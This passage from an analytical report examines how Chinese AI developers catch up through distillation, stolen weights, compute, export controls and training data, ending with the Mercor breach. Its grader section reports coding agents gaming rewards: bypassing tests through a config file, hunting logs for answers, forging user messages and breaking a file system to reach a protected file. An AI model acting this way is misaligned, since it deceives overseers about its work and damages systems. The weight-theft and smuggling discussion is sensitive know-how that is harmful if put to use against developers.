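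In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert roughly estimated the benefit. If each exchange in Anthropic's February figures contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, used 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of post-training. Lambert therefore thinks the distilled data could have meaningfully improved the two companies' models. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference.

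However, training a student on more answers from a strong model doesn't reliably make it better. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a student get worse after training on a particular teacher's output. The distiller has to do its own research to work out which answers to use and how to combine them with other data.

His main objection concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores on its own attempts. Another model's answers therefore can't replace those attempts, and generating the attempts uses most of the compute. Distilled answers mainly help the model get started. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, and the training software gives it eight attempts at each problem. It will solve only 0.8 per cent of the problems at least once. On the others every attempt fails, so the model can't learn from the scores which approach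 was better. If it first studies a stronger model's solutions and its success rate rises to one in five, it will solve 83 per cent of the problems at least once.

A developer can also get this start by paying its own experts to write solutions, or by letting the model make many more attempts and training it on the few that succeed. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to start from, and its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed these problems in R1 by starting with a small set of worked examples and adding further training stages. On the AIME, the base model, V3, scored 15.6 per cent, R1-Zero 71.0 and R1 79.8, so most of the gain was possible without the examples. This is good evidence for mathematics, where software can check the answers, but the result may not hold for tasks that are harder to score. V3's pretraining text also probably included some other models'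 output from the internet.

The argument is also weaker for the other uses of a copied model. Anthropic says some distillers wanted Claude to write the tens of thousands of different tasks that a reinforcement-learning run needs, and DeepSeek used it as a grader. Tasks and grades help during reinforcement learning itself, even though the student model still has to make its own attempts.

An article in Just Security argues that the distillation campaigns show China's apparent efficiency gains didn't come from engineering alone. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than the American advisory's. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese developers can follow American ones so closely. "Core" is too strong a word, because on the published evidence distillation saves these companies time and money on work they could mostly do anyway.

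### What the weights add to the answers

In the original form of distillation, described by three Google researchers in 2015, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Lambert points out that commercial interfaces don't reveal enough for this, so distillers now have to work from text. But someone with the weights can see the probability the model gives every possible next token.

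Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher gives one token a probability of 70 per cent, another 25 per cent and a third 5 per cent. An interface returns one of them, most often the first. With the weights, the thief can train the student on all three numbers by minimising

loss = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. A distiller who has only the text uses −log q for the single token that the teacher happened to pick. Averaged over enough samples, the two come to the same thing. The probabilities therefore mostly let the student learn as much from fewer answers.

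Copied weights also allow a method in which the student generates its own attempt and the copy scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. This gives the student detailed guidance on its own mistakes, which partly answers Lambert's objection about reinforcement learning. The method works best if both models divide text into tokens in the same way, so a thief designing a new model would probably adopt the copied model's tokenizer. A distiller working through an interface can request a written assessment of the student's attempt, but that is a much cruder guide.

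Someone running a copy of the weights can also record the reasoning that the developer hides, as the model produces it. DeepSeek, without access to the weights, asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. A reconstruction can leave out false starts or differ from what the model originally did.

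A private copy also avoids the developer's countermeasures. The American agencies advised developers to subtly change their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A distiller that didn't notice would train on worse data. Spreading requests over many accounts to avoid detection makes an interface awkward to use as a grader. Lambert thought it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had used Claude in a live reinforcement-learning run. A copy on the thief's own chips could grade attempts continuously.

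Copying a model through its interface has one large advantage over stealing its weights, because the developer keeps improving the model being copied. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A thief who had the old model's weights would have to steal the new model's weights too.

The interface also runs on the developer's chips, and Lambert describes distillation as a way for laboratories with money but too few chips to get more compute. For collecting answers alone, this advantage is probably modest. At the ten cents per million tokens that SemiAnalysis calculated for Kimi K3, generating 400 billion tokens would cost $40,000. Long answers could cost many times more than that average, but even at fifty times the price the total would be $2 million, which a thief with enough money to train a new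 frontier model could afford to spend on running the stolen one as its teacher.

### Passing on the gains from reinforcement learning

Much of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for approaches that succeed. A model that has found them can write out successful solutions for another model to train on, which lets the second model skip much of the search.

DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model of 32 billion parameters, much smaller than R1. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0 per cent on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce, it scored 72.6 per cent. Someone who steals a model like R1 therefore gets useful results of the developer's training system, even though the weights don't include the system itself.

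The thief still lacks the practice tasks, the scoring programs and the software that ran the training. The student can learn approaches that the copy already uses, but the thief needs its own reinforcement-learning system to find better ones. DeepSeek concluded much the same from its experiment, finding distillation economical and effective but thinking that going beyond the existing limits might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

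A thief can sometimes transfer the gains without generating any text, by subtracting the base model's weights from the finished model's and adding the difference to another model. This requires both sets of weights. The receiving model also needs the same layout and usually the same ancestor, so the method would not help a company whose own model had a different design. A thief who already had the base model would need to steal only the difference, which might compress into a much smaller file.

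Smaller files matter because one way to protect a frontier model is to limit how much data can leave the building where it runs. An intruder who could use the developer's chips might distil the model's reinforcement-learning gains into a small model and smuggle that out instead. The small model could probably keep many of the problem-solving habits reinforcement learning had produced, but it couldn't hold everything the much larger original had learned in pretraining.

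### Whether a copier can overtake

Student models have already passed their teachers, so Lambert rejects the common view that copying can close a gap but never put the copier in front. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once ahead of its larger Opus model, he thinks during the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He credits much of this to Anthropic's training Sonnet on the output of internal versions of Opus. A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths, as Moonshot did if the American agencies are right about its 18 models.

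The Sonnet example shows less about rivals, since Anthropic made both models and had the same training capacity behind each. A rival has to catch up with a developer that is still moving. Suppose the copied model is level with the frontier, and the rival takes L months to turn it into a successor. It loses d points in the transfer and gains g points from its own training, while the leader gains v_F points a month. The rival gets ahead if

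g > d + v_F × L

If the leader gains two points a month, a rival that takes six months must gain more than 12 points to overtake it, plus whatever it lost in the transfer. A rival that continues training from stolen weights loses nothing at the start (d = 0), but it still has to improve faster than the leader. A rival that distills the leader's model into a student that starts 4 points lower would need to gain more than 16.

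So a copier can overtake the leader only if its own training is better or the leader slows down. The copy might also raise g by supplying tasks and grades, and it could raise g much further if it could do AI research. A rival that could never have reached the frontier alone might therefore get there with a stolen model and then fall behind again.

The same sum shows why the measured lag of open-weight models is weak evidence about distillation. A developer that takes six months, loses 8 points in the transfer and gains 12 from its own training ends up 8 points behind, which was the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. A developer that takes four months, copies perfectly and adds nothing ends up with the same gap. Losing access to American models would affect the two developers very differently.

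Claude Mythos Preview is a more revealing case. Followers couldn't easily query it, yet five months later Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong cyber abilities of the same kind. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case involving a model of the Fable or Mythos class. Z.ai may still have learned from American models, since the agencies accuse it of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. But if Z.ai didn't have access to Mythos Preview, it must have developed much of GLM-5.3's skill at cyberattacks through its own training, or learned it from weaker models and then improved on them.

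## Computing power as the input that cannot be copied

A rival that copies a frontier model still needs chips to train a better one. It can buy, rent or smuggle them, but it can't copy them as it copied the model.

### Experiments, final runs and inference

AI developers need chips for experiments, for the final training runs for released models, and for inference. All three uses draw on the same stock of chips, so a company that gains customers faster than it gains chips has to slow its research or turn customers away.

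Final training runs take up a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

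The rest paid for experiments, for generating training data, and for models that the companies never released.

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, but they didn't give the cost of each model. Denain and Wu estimated how many calculations went into training each released model, then converted these into dollars using assumed rental prices of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The share of spending that went into this training is least certain for MiniMax, because much of it comes from one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, though that is probably too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably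 account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

Someone who steals a finished model benefits once from this spending, because the experiments shaped the final run, but would still have to pay for the next round of experiments. A rival with $500 million to spend on compute could have paid for OpenAI's final training runs in 2024, but only if it already knew what to train. OpenAI spent about another $4.5 billion on compute that year, much of it on working out what to train.

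The same figures can support the opposite view. If most of the cost is in searching, a follower who learns the answers can skip much of it, so Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. Even MiniMax spent more than three times as much on other research as on final runs, so it still had to experiment despite learning from the leaders.

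### How chips and methods combine

Effective compute counts both the chips and how well a developer uses them:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

At the rates given earlier, physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined fifteenfold. The table shows what happens if both trends continue, and what a rival that starts level with the leader would have if it kept up with only one.

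| Effective compute (start = 1) | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| More chips and better methods | 15 | 225 |
| More chips, old methods | 5 | 25 |
| Better methods, no extra chips | 3 | 9 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

At these rates, losing access to new chips sets a developer back more than losing access to new methods. After two years, a thief who stole every new method but added no chips would trail the leader by a factor of 25, while a rival that kept up in chips but learned no new methods would trail by a factor of nine.

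The fivefold figure is fairly reliable. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of four to six for frontier language models since 2020. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* earlier found that training compute for a broader group of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6.

The threefold figure is much less certain. It comes from a study by researchers at Epoch, MIT and Northeastern University. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months, MIT CSAIL reported. That is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Combined with the interval for physical compute, that range implies that effective compute grows between eightfold and 36-fold a year.

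Even that range may be too narrow. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used benchmark scores, training compute and release dates to estimate how fast methods improve. Its central estimate was sixfold a year, but the results for three families of models ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold.

Chips and methods may not be separate inputs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as training runs get bigger. If that is right, a small developer gets less than a threefold benefit from the same ideas, and some of the progress in methods would stop if compute stopped growing.

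Followers may need much less compute to reach a capability level that another developer has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the least training compute used to reach a given level fell 16- to 60-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that needed 1,000 chips to reach a certain level one year would need only about 17 to 63 the next. This helps a follower match last year's best model, but the leading models have improved by then.

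### Chips in the United States and China

The case for compute as a lasting advantage rests largely on how unevenly it is distributed among countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share by ownership at about 5 per cent at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips.

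China can't quickly make up the difference with its own factories. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with NVIDIA's 5.9 million. NVIDIA's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that began shipping in 2022, while NVIDIA's would equal 23 million.

Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of NVIDIA's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made that year, it would reach only about 11 per cent. By then the weakness of its processors would matter more, because export controls keep its manufacturer from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines.

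Software also makes Chinese chips harder to use. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (July 2025) reported that many Chinese developers used Huawei chips for inference and saved their NVIDIA chips for training. Huawei's own publicly known training runs had used only a few thousand chips.

That has started to change. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Chinese hardware can now train very large models. But even if each chip matched an H100, the cluster would have only about 3 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

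### Export controls at the end of 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2026 it loosened them for the H200, a later chip from the same generation as the H100, by agreeing to consider sales case by case. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

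Sales on that scale didn't happen, partly because the Chinese government limited them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so that stockpile had roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. On 17 November, NVIDIA said it was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume.

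Two days later, the United States closed another route to controlled chips. Chinese companies had been able to rent them abroad because the law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre they know will provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies operating there.

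The same rule formally abolished an export-control category for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created the category in January 2025, and that May the Trump administration had announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework containing it. So the American government has tightened its export controls on computing power while dropping the ones designed for weights. That choice concerns legal exports, though, and is little evidence of how hard the government thinks companies should work to prevent theft.

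### Anthropic's case for a lasting lead

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China. In the first, the US government tightens chip controls and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the second, it does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The paper argues that a lead in compute grows into a lead in everything else. A developer with more chips can run more experiments, so it finds better methods, which help it get more out of its chips. Talent and data matter too, but on this view they can't make up for a severe shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that with stronger restrictions the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

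The growth figures give a rough idea of how long a lead that would buy. If both sides have equally good methods and their effective compute grows at the same rate,

lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(annual growth in effective compute)

If the gap is 11-fold and effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the follower is between ten and eleven months behind. The lag is about 14 months if growth is only eightfold a year, and about eight months if it is 36-fold. A 12-month lead is therefore plausible. A 24-month lead would require a 225-fold gap at fifteenfold growth, so Anthropic's upper figure depends on American developers also having much better methods. If Chinese methods were a year behind, the total gap would be about 33-fold and the lag between 15 and 16 months. The calculation also assumes that each side's leading developers have the same share of their country's chips, which may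 not be true.

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers whose models are cheaper, and tighter controls would make it harder for them to improve those models and serve customers. Anthropic also asks the government to promote exports of American AI, which it sells. The paper's account of the chip shortage agrees with Epoch's independent estimates, so that part doesn't depend on trusting the company. Its claim that Chinese developers have kept up through talent, loopholes and distillation is harder to check, because nobody has measured how much each contributed.

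### Chips age too

A developer can't buy a lead in chips once and keep it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance a dollar buys has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so a company that waits two years gets about 2.2 times as much for its money. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that by January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of NVIDIA's AI revenue and the B300 most of it.

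The total supply also grows quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. A company that owned 3 per cent of it at the start of the year and bought nothing more would have had 1 per cent at the end.

Old chips can fall behind even faster at running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have more of the memory and communication speed that agents need.

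Chips hold their value much longer than models do. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the three months to late October 2026, although that generation of chips first went on sale in 2022. Few customers would pay much for access to a language model from 2022. A company can also download a better model for free when a developer releases one, but it has to buy new chips.

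### Smuggled and rented chips

Many AI chips have been smuggled into China despite export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the total had reached the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of the country's AI compute, though only about 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate combines evidence on chips missing from legitimate supply chains with evidence on the number of dealers selling them in China. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so the 90 per cent interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

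In the largest known case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips through a front company. Trade statistics also suggest diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggling therefore weakens the claim that compute gives a secure advantage, but it is a much harder way to catch up than copying a file. The smugglers had to buy hundreds of thousands of chips, often at a premium, and move them across borders, which left traces in customs records and company accounts.

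Renting was simpler because it was mostly legal. Anthropic's paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on controlled American chips in South-East Asia. The November rule threatens that arrangement, but by early December it was too recent to have shown much effect. Chinese companies could try to hide who is using a data centre, or spread their work over many small ones. The rule addresses the second tactic by counting linked data centres together.

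### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company doing more with fewer chips. The $5.6 million it reported for V3's final run comes from 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA H800s, a less powerful version of the H100 made for China, at an assumed $2 an hour. If that run took the same share of R&D compute as final runs did at the three companies Denain and Wu studied, all the compute behind V3 would have cost about $25 million to $58 million. That is still far less than the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on its final runs alone in 2024.

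R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3, looked even more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, the OpenAI model it roughly matched on some tests, though the estimate for o1 is speculative. OpenAI had released an early version of o1 about four months before R1, and even at MIRI's fastest rate of catch-up, four months would cut the compute needed only about fourfold. So either DeepSeek was unusually efficient, or OpenAI had finished o1 long before releasing it, or the estimate for o1 is too high.

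Many commentators concluded from DeepSeek's success that export controls had failed and that developers didn't need huge numbers of chips. Gregory Allen told Congress that parts of the first claim had some merit but that the second was wrong, because the $5.6 million figure leaves out hundreds of experiments.

DeepSeek's later behaviour supports him. According to American government and media reports cited in Anthropic's paper, the company trained its latest model as of May 2026 on advanced chips that the United States had banned from sale to China. It still wanted better hardware after improving its methods. A developer that learns to get three times as much from each chip can use the gain to train a stronger model, and its competitors will probably do the same once they learn the method.

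### Three ways to catch up with less compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways for a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute to keep up. Each has to help that laboratory more than it helps the leaders, because a method that makes everyone twice as efficient leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

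The poorer laboratory could invent better methods than the leaders, which is the only one of the three options that could put it ahead. A shortage of chips encourages efficient use of compute, and DeepSeek has produced several important techniques for saving it. But testing whether an idea works at large scale takes compute, and the leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google developed the transformer and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models, so Epoch thinks the richer laboratories probably have the advantage in inventing new methods.

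A follower could copy the leaders' inventions. After Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team took about seven months to build a similar but less accurate program with roughly half the compute. It scored 80 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several companies also built their own reasoning models within months of o1. But even a follower that understands a new method immediately needs perhaps three months for a new training run. The leaders can also copy the follower's ideas, especially when it publishes them.

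The third way is distillation, which means training on the output of the leaders' models. Epoch thinks this helps most, because the leaders have less to gain from imitating weaker models. It could cut the compute needed several-fold. Olmo 3 is among the better evidence for this. It beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation alone probably saved less.

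Epoch concluded that the three together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. They could still shorten the lag considerably. If distillation reduced a tenfold gap to threefold, the formula above would put the follower about five months behind instead of ten. Most estimates of the lag of open-weight models in 2026 fall between three and seven months. The growth rates are uncertain, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a follower can have far less compute and still be only a few months behind.

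Little has happened since April to overturn that conclusion. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in November, it was about two months behind the best public closed models. The third way may become harder, because American developers are trying to block distillation and have kept some of their strongest models from the public. New limits on rented chips would make all three ways harder, since even a laboratory that copies needs compute for its own experiments and training.

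Chinese developers also have less money to spend on other chips. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia will struggle to outbid American companies for the chips available elsewhere.

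## Data pipelines and reinforcement-learning infrastructure

Even with plenty of chips, a developer needs data and software to train a model. Pretraining requires a huge amount of filtered text. Reinforcement learning requires tasks, environments in which to attempt them, a way to score the attempts, and software that runs thousands of attempts at once. Almost all of this is stored as files, so a thief could copy it, but developers have to keep replacing much of it as their models improve.

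### Text, experts and environments

Most developers start from the same text. One Chinese researcher told Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, how much he loved Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages. Developers differ in how they filter and mix the text. Their programs remove duplicates, menus and adverts, score pages for quality, and set how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose the model is trained on. At about four bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens of filtered text would take up 80 terabytes, 40 times the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. A thief might do better to take the filtering programs, which are tiny, and run them on the public archive.

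Little on the web explains how a radiologist reads a difficult scan or a lawyer checks a contract, so developers pay for experts' written reasoning. Mercor and competitors such as Surge and Turing recruit the experts, check their work and increasingly sell reinforcement-learning environments too.

An environment consists of a setting in which a model works, such as a copy of a software project, and the actions the model can take there. A task adds an instruction and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people at AI developers and environment start-ups, give the example of an imitation Airbnb website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. One imitation website or spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

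### One coding task, from prompt to updated weights

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to train coding agents. Each task includes a bug report, the project's code from before the fix, the other software the project needs, and a set of tests.

Suppose the trainer, the program that manages the training run, has to collect eight attempts at fixing one bug. It opens eight sandboxes, which are isolated environments that should keep the model's commands from doing harm elsewhere, and puts a fresh copy of the project in each. The model reads the bug report, opens some files, edits a line, runs the code and reads the error message. This can go on for many turns. In the runs that Yan and colleagues sampled, sandboxes spent 74 to 91 per cent of their time waiting for the model's next command.

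When an attempt ends, the trainer extracts the model's changes and applies them to a clean copy of the project in a separate sandbox. It runs the tests there and gives the attempt a score of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

Amazon turns these scores into changes to the weights with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

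advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in the successful attempts become slightly more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. It doesn't identify which command fixed the bug, so it rewards useless steps in a successful attempt along with the useful ones, and the useful steps stand out only after many tasks.

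The trainer sends the new weights to the chips that run the model, and later attempts use them. Some attempts take much longer than others, so large systems don't wait for every attempt to finish. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework, starts generating the next batch of attempts while the trainer is still updating the weights using the last one. Some attempts therefore come from a slightly older version of the model, and the algorithm has to allow for that.

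Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, with up to 11,858 open at once. DeepSeek works on a larger scale. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one cluster of about 160 machines handles about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and as many as 380,000 at once. DeepSeek's count covers all kinds of training and testing, while Amazon's covers only coding agents.

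### Graders that resist gaming

The people Barber and Denain consulted worried most about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding model might find the real fix in a later version of the project. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system that hides the project's history and restricts internet access while the model attempts the task. Amazon's trainer discards any changes to the files that configure the tests, because an earlier agent had used one of these files to bypass the tests.

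DeepSeek's agents searched system logs for leftover answers and tried to forge messages from the user. After the company restricted file access, one agent tried to reach a protected file by swapping its contents with another file's. The attempt damaged the file system and forced it to shut down.

Graders can also be wrong when nobody is cheating. Yan and colleagues submitted 500 known-correct fixes and found that 15 got different verdicts under different conditions, mostly because some tests needed the internet. Before training, Amazon now checks that each task's correct fix passes and that an empty one fails. This check rejected two tasks from a well-known benchmark because the empty fix passed.

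### What the weights leave out and what wears out

A model's weights don't contain the infrastructure used to train it. When a model is trained to fix bugs, it receives the bug report and the results of its own commands, but the tests that grade its work run in a sandbox it can't access. Even a model that could reproduce everything it received in training couldn't reproduce those tests. The weights retain only the behaviors that led to high scores, such as running a program before reporting that it is fixed.

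The sandbox software can last for several generations of models. DeepSeek has used DSec for every model from V3.2 to V4.1, though it keeps having to close new loopholes. Tasks stop being useful sooner, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt gets the same score. A model that solves a task 95 per cent of the time will succeed in all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, wasting the compute spent on them. Barber and Denain report that developers might drop a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Several of the people they consulted also wanted a minimum success rate of 2 or 3 per cent.

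Tasks that have become too easy for the leader's model may still be the right difficulty for a follower's. If the follower's model is six months behind, these tasks could be more useful to it than the newest ones. A stolen collection may also include tasks that no current model can solve, which would become useful later. The collection could therefore last a follower longer than it would have lasted its owner, but eventually the follower would have to make or buy new tasks.

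### Spending on data and on reinforcement learning

Barber and Denain collected these rough prices, some of them from other companies' estimates:

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Imitation of a simple website | $20,000 |
| Detailed imitation of a product such as Slack | $300,000 |
| Compute used to train on one task | $2,400 |

Customers pay four to five times as much for exclusive use of a task or environment. Without exclusivity, the supplier can sell the same files to several developers, so a rival may be able to buy them instead of stealing them.

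In 2025, Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks. Even so, $1 billion is much less than the roughly $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on R&D compute in 2026.

Spending on expert data is growing quickly. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. About 91 per cent of that revenue came from companies that make AI models. Scale AI, once one of the largest suppliers, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, but Meta has since absorbed most of the company.

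Someone who stole 10,000 tasks worth $1,000 each would save $10 million, but training on them would still cost about $24 million in compute, using the figure in the table. That figure comes from Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments and so has an interest in showing that training on cheap tasks wastes expensive compute.

Reinforcement learning also takes up a growing share of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all of post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took 17 per cent of the compute in one full development pipeline, or about 1.4 million chip-hours, excluding the compute used to generate data beforehand. The leading closed developers rarely publish such figures, so their share could be quite different.

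More reinforcement learning isn't always the best use of compute, so a developer with excellent training environments still needs a good base model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a given compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. But in larger models, extra reinforcement learning barely changed how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, and additional pretraining could help more.

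### China's data market

Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, found no full equivalent of the American data industry in China. One team had tried Chinese suppliers and decided they were a waste of time because the quality was so unreliable. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* names Dataocean AI, Datatang, and branches of Baidu and Tencent as Chinese suppliers, so the main problem seems to be quality.

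According to the blog, independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot distil largely because of this shortage. Laboratories inside companies like Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from the rest of the business, so the author thought they had less need to distil. Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba make that distinction less convincing.

The author also expects the shortage to be much easier to fix than China's lack of advanced chipmaking machines. That seems right, since China has plenty of doctors and engineers, and a data company needs little equipment. Learning to manage these experts may take longer. Barber and Denain's industry contacts said experts weren't that hard to find but their work was hard to check, partly because contractors may secretly have a chatbot do the work.

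### The Mercor breach

In late March 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed it. Another group, Lapsus$, soon claimed to have taken about four terabytes of data from Mercor. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM but hadn't answered specific questions about Lapsus$'s claims. The samples that Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

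The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) divides the allegedly stolen data into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These categories make up the full four terabytes, and none is described as customers' training data. The files could still include such data, because thousands of written tasks would fit into a few gigabytes and environments are partly source code. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the exposed material also included computer screenshots, which might show what contractors were working on.

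The breach may also have revealed how Mercor's customers choose and label data, and some details of their training strategies. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects. Neither appears to have said publicly what it lost, and there is no public evidence that a rival trained a model on the stolen files.

Kannegieter reports that the data was allegedly on sale for $1 million to any number of buyers, while Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day. If the files included a large share of the contractors' work, buyers could get it for a small fraction of what Mercor had paid. The low price could equally mean that the files contained little an AI developer would want, or that the thieves didn't know what they had.

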